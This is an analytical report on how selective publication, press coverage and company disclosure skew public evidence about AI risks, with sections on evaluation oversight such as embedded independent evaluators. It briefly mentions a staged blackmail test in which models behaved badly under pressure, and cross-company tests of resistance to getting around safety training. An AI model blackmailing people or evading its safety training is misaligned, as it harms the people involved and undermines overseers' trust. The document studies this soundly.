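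Two months before that report, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published an experiment on this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

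Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. So few people finished that the trial can't establish that AI made no difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative success rate runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

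If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

Other results leaned in AI's favour. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison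 they planned.

These results are easy to report selectively. A writer could quote the 5.2% and 6.6% to reassure people, or the 21 steps out of 22 to alarm them. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gave both sides in its public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It reported no significant advantage on the core tasks but described "a positive trend".

One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, suggests that bad advice also contributed. The analysis examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. At one planning step, which participants could do entirely on a computer,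 the trial had counted 56 of 60 AI users as correct. According to the notebooks, only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded in the laboratory.

The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. The trial may therefore understate how much current AI would help a beginner, a common problem with academic papers that test outdated models. The team didn't repeat the laboratory work with newer models, so nobody knows how many more people would have finished with their help.

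Trials like this one can't easily keep up with new models. It took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a post by a member of the trial's team (METR, 2026). AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do.

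The faster tests have given more worrying results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI did substantially better on computer-based biology problems than beginners with only the internet. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a beginner can answer a question correctly and still fail in the laboratory.

To prove that AI can help someone make a biological weapon, researchers would have to make parts of one, which would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, Hindustan Times notes. The most direct evidence may therefore never exist. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence, since no attack on that scale has happened. Because of the legal and ethical limits on research, a lack of proof is less reassuring here than it would be for most products.

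Nobody seems to have counted the articles about the trial, so it is hard to say how much attention it got. Hindustan Times described it at some length and mentioned that both groups had found YouTube the most useful resource. But the article's headline was about how AI could enable bioterrorism, so someone who read only the headline would have missed the null result. The *Times* report on chatbots' answers had a much simpler message, and SFist and Futurism both repeated it in their headlines.

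Specialists did notice the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the outcome. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. They also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of the change. A small change was sensible because the trial couldn't rule out a large benefit from AI.

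### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It may not be a better guide to AI's dangers than headlines, because many of its cases come from newspaper articles, as Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected 2,724 articles linked to 529 of the database's incidents, an average of about five per incident.

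A database built this way partly measures what interests reporters. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 similar harms every year, and reporters cover 20 of them one year and 40 the next. The number of entries will double even though AI is no more dangerous. If reporters then lose interest, the number will fall even if the harms are increasing.

Some harms are also much easier to report than others. Someone arrested because of a mistaken face match knows something has gone wrong and can call a journalist, but someone denied a loan by a faulty model may never find out that a model was involved. Journalists do also uncover harms that companies would rather not report. Allaham and colleagues give the example of the Dutch child benefits scandal, which investigative reporters helped to expose.

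To see which risks the news covers, they collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in six countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into seven categories. An article could count towards several categories. These are the shares of articles that mentioned three of them:

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
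|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

A database drawn mainly from South African newspapers would therefore contain a different mix of harms from one drawn from Israeli newspapers, even if the same harms had occurred in both countries. The differences in coverage may partly reflect real differences in how AI affects people in each country, which the study didn't measure. The study also left out paywalled articles and those in other languages, a serious gap for India and South Africa.

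In the United States, 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, but their concerns differed. Right-wing outlets often meant bias against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported cases such as mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour.

The same researchers looked at 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect, 50.6% covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks and threats to people's rights. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, such as human extinction and loss of control over AI, and 1.9% covered environmental risks. GPT-4o was less reliable at sorting these articles, and the researchers reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of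 the cases people had identified.

The figures up to October 2024 don't support the complaint that the press writes about little except killer robots. They can't show whether 7.2% is too much or too little, because nobody knows how large the danger is. The share may have been much higher in September 2026, when Coxon's warning was in the news.

### Which way each kind of evidence leans

Selection probably makes staged tests such as the blackmail scenario look more alarming than they should. The tests are sound evidence that models can behave badly under pressure, but people who hear the results but not how the tests were set up are likely to overestimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

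There is less reason to think the public overestimates AI's ability to hack, because Mythos Preview passed a difficult independent test and companies keep some of their strongest models private. No one knows whether selection makes the risk of extinction look higher or lower than it is. Publicity favours the most frightening forecasts, but no one can test by experiment whether they are too high.

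In biology, the answer depends on the date and on who is using the model. Benchmarks and alarming chatbot answers made mid-2025 models look more useful to beginners than they proved to be in the laboratory. The laboratory trial may now make AI look weaker than it is, because newer models give better advice. There is too little evidence about trained biologists to say whether selection makes AI look more or less dangerous when they use it.

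Incidents inside AI companies are the clearest case of AI looking safer than it is. Outsiders can't count incidents that companies haven't disclosed, so the public record at any time is probably missing some serious ones. When several late disclosures come out close together, AI can briefly look more dangerous than it is.

News coverage probably gives people a picture of everyday AI harms that is distorted as well as incomplete. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach an incident database, while harms that victims can't trace to AI may never appear. Someone who relies on the database could overestimate how often AI leads to wrongful arrests and underestimate how often it wrongly denies people loans.

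## How should a reader weigh a result that was selected for attention?

A reader who knows that a kind of evidence tends to be exaggerated still has to work out how much to discount a particular report. Suppose a company announces that its model passed a test of hacking skill. The reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, but only by treating the announcement as the evidence. If the company would have announced something anyway, the reader learns very little from the announcement.

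### Bayes' rule for announcements

Let C mean that the model has the skill and A that the reader sees this announcement. Then

P(C | A) = P(A | C) · P(C) / [P(A | C) · P(C) + P(A | not C) · P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the prior, the probability the reader gave C beforehand, and P(A | C) is the chance of seeing the announcement if the model has the skill.

Suppose the prior probability that a model has the skill is 20%, a model with the skill passes the test 80% of the time, and a model without it passes 10% of the time by luck. Out of 1,000 such models, 160 of the 200 with the skill pass, and so do 80 of the 800 without it. If the company planned a single test and its model passed, the probability that the model has the skill is 160/240, or 67%.

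Now suppose the company ran ten independent tests and would have announced any pass. Almost every model with the skill passes at least once, but so do 65% of those without it (1 − 0.9^10), or about 521 of the 800. The same announcement now raises the probability that the model has the skill to only 28% (200/721).

The ten tests would rarely be independent in practice. If they were so alike that a model passed all of them or none, running ten would be no different from running one, and the answer would be 67% again. Real cases should fall between 28% and 67%.

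A reader who doesn't know how many tests the company ran has to average over the possibilities. If one test and ten independent tests seem equally likely, the probability is 37%. That is closer to the 28% for ten tests than to the 67% for one, because a company that runs ten tests is more likely to have something to announce. Knowing how many tests the model passed and failed would help far more. If the company disclosed that its model had passed one test and failed nine, the probability would drop below 1 in 100,000. This is why it was useful to learn that OpenAI's mathematics model had been given about 4,000 problems.

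Some selection shouldn't change how a reader treats a published result. If a company runs one test and announces a pass, the reader should still put the probability that the model has the skill at 67%, even if the company would have hidden a failure. The same is true if the company publishes only half of its passes, chosen by a coin toss, because the toss halves the chance of an announcement whether or not the model has the skill. A reader should worry about selection that gives a model without the skill extra chances to produce the announcement.

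### What silence implies

If everyone knows that the company ran the ten independent tests and would have announced a pass, silence is devastating. The probability that the model has the skill falls from 20% to less than 1 in 10 million. But outsiders seldom know that the tests took place. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, include this doubt in their formula for what people should believe when nothing appears. Applied to the example, it is

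P(C | silence) = P(C) · (1 − q · P(pass | C)) / (1 − q · P(pass))

where q is the chance that the company ran the tests at all, and "pass" means at least one pass in ten.

| Chance that the company ran the tests | Probability of the skill after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 19.4% |

If there is even a 10% chance that nobody ran the tests, a lack of reports loses most of its value as evidence. For the cases near the bottom of the table, a reader who ignores it loses almost no information.

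Secrecy weakens the inference in the same way. If the company certainly ran the tests but keeps a pass to itself half the time, the probability that the model has the skill is again 15.6%. Silence can even be evidence that the model has the skill. If the company investigates each pass and keeps 90% of the genuine ones secret because they could help criminals, but only 10% of the lucky ones, silence raises the probability from 20% to about 35%. So for hacking and biological weapons, where companies have good reasons to withhold details, a month without announcements is weak evidence that nothing happened.

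### When only unusual results make the news

News editors add another round of selection. In *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), the economist Kristoffer Nimark works out how a sensible reader should interpret it. He starts from the newsroom saying that a dog biting a man is not news but a man biting a dog is, and defines a man-bites-dog signal as one that is more likely to be available when the event behind it is more unusual. By Bayes' rule, the existence of a story is evidence that something unusual happened, even before anyone reads it.

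Suppose 10% of AI results are leaps far beyond earlier models, and the press covers 80% of leaps and 5% of everything else. Out of 1,000 results, the press covers 80 of the 100 leaps and 45 of the 900 ordinary results. Leaps therefore make up 80 of the 125 covered results, or 64%. Of the 875 uncovered results, only 20, or about 2%, are leaps.

When a new result is in the news, a reader is right to put the chance that it is a leap at 64% rather than 10%. It doesn't follow that 64% of all AI results are leaps, although the field looks that way to someone who knows it only from the news.

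Nimark's example is a television segment on the day's biggest share-price movements. A viewer who hears that a company is on the list knows that its price has moved a lot, but not yet in which direction. News can therefore leave people less certain than before. In the AI example, the reader began 90% sure that the result was ordinary and is now only 64% sure that it is a leap. A clear and detailed article would resolve this uncertainty, but a vague one might leave the reader less able to guess correctly than no story at all.

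Failures can be unusual too. If another 10% of results are flops, and the press also covers 80% of those, then leaps and flops each make up 40% of covered results. Ordinary results make up the other 20%, although they are 80% of all results. Most coverage would then be of extreme results, even though the press had no bias for or against AI.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much man-bites-dog reporting matters in practice. Nimark fitted his model to American economic data to see whether such reporting could explain why the economy is sometimes much more volatile than usual. His model fitted better than one without public news about productivity, but the best fit came from a version in which that news arrived every quarter, however ordinary it was. He acknowledged that this casts some doubt on the mechanism, but he found qualified support for it because public news mattered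 more in volatile periods.

### The case for publishing surprises

An editor who favours surprising results distorts the record but may still serve readers well. Frankel and Kasy ask which studies a journal should publish if its only aim is to help the public make better decisions and each publication takes attention away from something else.

Whether a result deserves a headline depends partly on what people would do if they never heard of it. Suppose a hospital doesn't use a certain AI tool for reading X-rays. A study that finds a large benefit could lead the hospital to start using it, but one that finds no benefit would only use up attention, because the hospital would carry on as before. If the hospital already uses the tool, the useful study is one that finds harm.

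A result is worth publishing on these grounds only if it changes people's beliefs, and the most spectacular number may not change them much. For example, a manager might expect an AI assistant to save programmers 10% of their time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The three studies below each report a saving two standard errors above the manager's expectation.

| Saving reported | Standard error, in points | Manager's estimate afterwards |
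|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2 | 13.8% |
| 30% | 10 | 20% |
| 70% | 30 | 16% |

The study that found 70% would make the best headline, but it is so imprecise that a sensible manager would revise their estimate less after reading it than after reading the study that found 30%.

Frankel and Kasy also prove that if publication depends in any way on the size of a result, the usual statistical methods give wrong answers when applied to published studies. People who know the publication rule can correct for it, but those who assume that no study took place when none was published will hold distorted beliefs. A precise null result can also be worth publishing because it can prevent later mistakes. If schools already know of a careful trial in which an AI tutor made no difference, they are less likely to waste money when a small, noisy study finds a large benefit the following year.

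The argument for favoring surprising results is weaker when studies may be faulty, because a surprising result is also more likely to come from a programming error or invented data. Kasy (2021) accepts that doubts about quality can justify somewhat favoring unsurprising findings. The study of AI in materials research that MIT later disowned would easily have counted as surprising.

More importantly, this theory describes what an ideal journal should do. Frankel and Kasy assume that the journal shares the public's goals, and they deliberately leave out the incentives of researchers and journals. An AI company choosing its headline figure, or an editor with a traffic target, might only by coincidence pick the same result as the ideal journal.

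### Selection that leaves no trace

Statisticians can sometimes detect selection from the published results. If researchers keep trying until a result becomes statistically significant, an unusually large number of results will lie just above the threshold. But Faridani (2026) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that other kinds of selection can't be detected this way, no matter how many results are examined.

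He works with t-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error. In an honest literature, each t-statistic is a true effect, measured in standard errors, plus one draw of random noise from the standard normal distribution. Now suppose that every researcher runs two analyses and reports the higher t-statistic, and that the true effects also follow a standard normal distribution. Each reported number is then

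one normal draw (the true effect) + the larger of two normal draws (the noise)

Swapping the labels makes the single draw the noise and the larger of the two draws the true effect. The same formula then describes a literature of unselected results about effects that really are larger. This literature and the selected one contain exactly the same pattern of numbers, so no test of those numbers can distinguish them.

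In another of Faridani's examples, the true effects again follow a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative. An editor calculates from each result the probability that the true effect is positive, then publishes the result with that probability. The published t-statistics have exactly the same distribution as those from a field that publishes every result and where every true effect is positive, yet a third of them come from studies whose true effect is negative.

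Faridani also designed a test that can, with enough data, detect any selection that leaves a trace in the t-statistics. He applied it to 19,155 t-statistics from leading economics journals and found distortions in all four research methods he examined. He found none in 17,680 results from large medical trials. The medical result is good news, but his proof means it can't rule out selection that matters but leaves no trace.

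His proof covers only evidence from the reported statistics, so a list of the analyses the researchers had planned could still show what they left out. Readers of AI papers often have even less to examine than economists do, since few benchmark papers use statistical tests to compare results.

### Do people allow for what they can't see?

All this assumes a reader who thinks about the missing results. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people do, in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Participants earned money for estimating the average of six numbers drawn by a computer, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. A participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, adding others only if fewer than three agreed. The participants knew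 this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

In one round, a participant who saw 150 and guessed "above" was then shown 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. Participants in a comparison group, who saw a 70 for each hidden number, answered 109.79 on average. Those who had to work out the hidden numbers answered 119.36 on average.

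That average combines two very different kinds of people. Across three versions of the experiment, 60% of participants most often either made the full correction or made none and averaged the numbers on the screen. Practice didn't help, though it had in the earlier experiment on silence. People who had already done six similar tasks, and learned the right answer each time, made the same mistake as everyone else. A short reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers had never come to mind.

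Watching other people succeed can mislead in a similar way. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence that participants in an investment game failed to account for selection when learning from other people's outcomes. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects and so have fewer failures for others to see. A company that copies the successful AI projects of well-run competitors could make the same mistake if it never hears about the projects they rejected.

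### Which forecasts get published

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities are also selected for attention. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2015, argues that early dates are more likely to reach the public, because a person who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to write a book about it than a person who expects it in a century, and publishers have more reason to want the book. Collecting forecasts can add to this bias. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will mention it, but those who expect it later may not, so their predictions aren't recorded.

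Surveys should be less affected by this selection, because they include people who wouldn't have volunteered an opinion. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and found that the public statements gave earlier dates, by less than a decade.

Surveys may also be biased by who becomes an expert. People who think AI will advance quickly are more likely to choose a career in it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reviews forecasts in which researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field. Those gaps may be too large for optimism alone to explain, since the people closest to the technology may know more about it.

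Recent surveys show how much AI forecasts depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses answers from 421 volunteers, recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for a panel of AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work, so it should be easier to meet than the volunteers' definition in that respect. However, the panel was asked when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than when AGI arrives.

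An unrepresentative group can still forecast well, and the volunteers' median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. They predicted 40% on the FrontierMath mathematics test, for example, and the best score was 40.7%. Their biggest miss was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they predicted 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because many of them expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that might invite scrutiny. They apparently overcorrected for selective publication. Accuracy on one year of benchmarks is also weak evidence about 2030, and the volunteers who expected such machines by then forecast no better than the rest.

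The expert panel forecast too little progress on at least one benchmark. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

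A reader's comment below that article points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models together had solved three. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The question also asked for the highest score by any model, which luck tends to push up, although forecasters could have allowed for that. The case for underestimation also has other support. In an earlier study, the institute found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. In spring 2026, its experts predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

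These findings are compatible. Published dates can be earlier than most informed people expect, even though most informed people are too slow to expect progress on benchmarks. A reader who adds a decade to every published date to correct for selection would be moving towards an average opinion that has recently been too low on those tests. Whether benchmark progress brings AGI closer is a separate question.

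Newspapers can also introduce errors by picking a single number from a forecast. A forecaster may think 2028 is the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but see only a 50% chance of it arriving by 2031. The first year is the forecast's mode and the second is its median. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that press reports had compared its old mode with its new medians, which makes a forecast look as if it has moved further than it has. The team admitted that it hadn't displayed the matching figures prominently.

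### Does coverage change what people believe?

The available before-and-after comparisons show little change in public opinion about AI. We would expect a larger change after a burst of dramatic AI stories if many readers took what they saw at face value. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity rates 8.

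| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Matt Shumer's essay and the Moltbook screenshots both went viral between the two surveys, yet the public's average answer hardly changed. Perhaps many people never saw these stories or didn't believe them, or excited and sceptical coverage cancelled each other out. The superforecasters changed their answers most, but they may have been responding to test results or their own use of the models as much as to the news.

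The 421 volunteers predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The figure was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else hears about it. But this is a demanding measure of public concern, because someone can worry about AI and still think that prices or crime matter more. Both sets of figures also predate the extinction warnings of September 2026, and neither covers government officials, who may read different things and have more reason to act on what they read.

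To measure the effect of coverage itself, researchers would have to randomly give some people the stories that went viral and others a fuller set of results, and ask both groups for their views weeks later. Enke assigned people at random, so his experiment shows that hiding part of the evidence changed their answers. But his participants were estimating the average of six numbers they had no opinion about, while most people who read a story about AI already have opinions on the subject.

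## Which remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

Many readers don't account for results that go unreported, so reformers have tried to get those results reported. Medical researchers have had more than twenty years to see how one such remedy works. Most remedies in AI are so new that the only evidence is a few reports and the terms of some agreements.

### Registering a plan before the test

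Researchers who preregister a study's plan can still run other analyses afterwards, but readers can tell which one they had planned.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Researchers had preregistered none of the trials published before 2000 and all of the later ones.

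| Effect on the trial's main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed to this drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers used placebos for comparison about as often in both periods, so comparisons with stronger treatments don't explain the drop. But companies may have had fewer good heart drugs to test.

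The best evidence for preregistration comes from the later trials' other measurements. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that wasn't the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the old rate of 57%.

Some journals go further with registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Chris Chambers, who chairs a committee that supports the format, says on the Center for Open Science website that authors no longer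 gain from producing "the most beautiful story". The comparison wasn't randomized, though, and researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

If reviewers take six months to approve a study plan that names a specific AI model, a better model will probably be out before testing starts. Researchers could instead register a rule for choosing the model, such as "the top model on this index on the first day of testing".

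Preregistration is also easier to cheat on in AI than in medicine. A heart trial takes years and needs patients, so a company can't easily run one in secret and register it later, but it could run a benchmark ten times in a week and then register a plan for the version that worked. An AI registration is most convincing when an outsider withholds the test questions until the plan is public. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether the makers of an evaluation preregistered their design before building it. Preregistering the design would discourage them from changing the test to suit a favourite model, but a company could still run the finished test and not publish the score.

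### Publishing every run

If a company published every run, it could not gain by reporting only its luckiest score, which is why Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the scores of private variants. But developers test unfinished versions throughout training, and some runs fail because of a bug in the harness, so readers would learn nothing about the finished model from much of a complete log. Competitors could also use the log to learn how the company trained the model.

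An easier remedy would be to publish the number of variants and attempts and the rule for choosing the headline score. In the earlier example of 27 equally good variants, a reader who knew the number could subtract up to 3 points from the score. OpenAI did something similar when it disclosed how many problems it had given its mathematics model.

Checklists deal with the conditions of a test. Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI for studies that test ready-made models on practical tasks. Guidelines for related kinds of study include STARD-AI, for research on the accuracy of AI in diagnosis, and the 19-item TRIPOD-LLM, for prediction models that use language models. Gringras and Salahshoor hope VERSIO-AI will be built into whichever guideline already applies to a study, and used separately only where there isn't one.

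A checklist for reporting AI studies, published in May 2026, is too new for anyone to know whether it improves papers. At best, readers would learn which model and settings a study used. Newspapers could still leave those details out of their headlines, and the checklist would not help with studies that researchers never write up.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a similar standard for companies' reports on chemical and biological tests. A company must at least say which versions of a model it tested, whether any was identical to the released version, and which safeguards were on. For full credit, a company that did not test the released version must estimate how its abilities differ from those of the versions tested. A rule like this would have exposed the difference between the Llama 4 model on Arena and the one people could download. But the standard applies only to tests a company decides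 to report.

### Letting someone else run the test

When a benchmark's owner runs the test, the company that made the model can't choose the harness alone. The public knows GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3, as well as its score with OpenAI's settings, because ARC Prize ran its own tests. The company still decides which score to advertise. The owner may also depend on the company, as with FrontierMath, whose development OpenAI paid for.

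Government testers don't need AI companies as customers, and they can test dangerous skills that a university couldn't safely study. The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability. But governments have often relied on companies to volunteer. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the US AI Safety Institute, so they could withhold bad ones.

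Competitors can also test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from their own safety tests of each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, but judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to get around their safety training. Rivals have a good reason to look for faults, and both companies published some. But each had released a newer model by the time the results came out.

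### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who tests a finished model can't see what happened during training or which internal results the company left out. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both had sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. That delay can protect people until a flaw is fixed, but the public also learns about it later.

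On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI named its first four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a great deal:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
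| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

METR's access has limits even at Anthropic, where customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits.

OpenAI's programme is further from what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused. But it will tell the public nothing about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about.

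Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that another assessor, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months, but that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report.

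Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. He thought it might meet OpenAI's separate, weaker commitment under an accord that AI companies signed at the White House. That seems right, given Transluce's description of its access.

Some evaluators have weaker financial ties than others to the companies they assess. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, although the companies supply computing power or free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore has more to lose than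 METR if its report upsets Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Unpaid evaluators also need companies to renew their access, which could make them cautious. METR has still criticized companies that give it access. METR (2026) wrote in May that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic continued to work with METR.

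### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what inside access can add. Anthropic arranged the study before Amodei's pledge and treats the two as separate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

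In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

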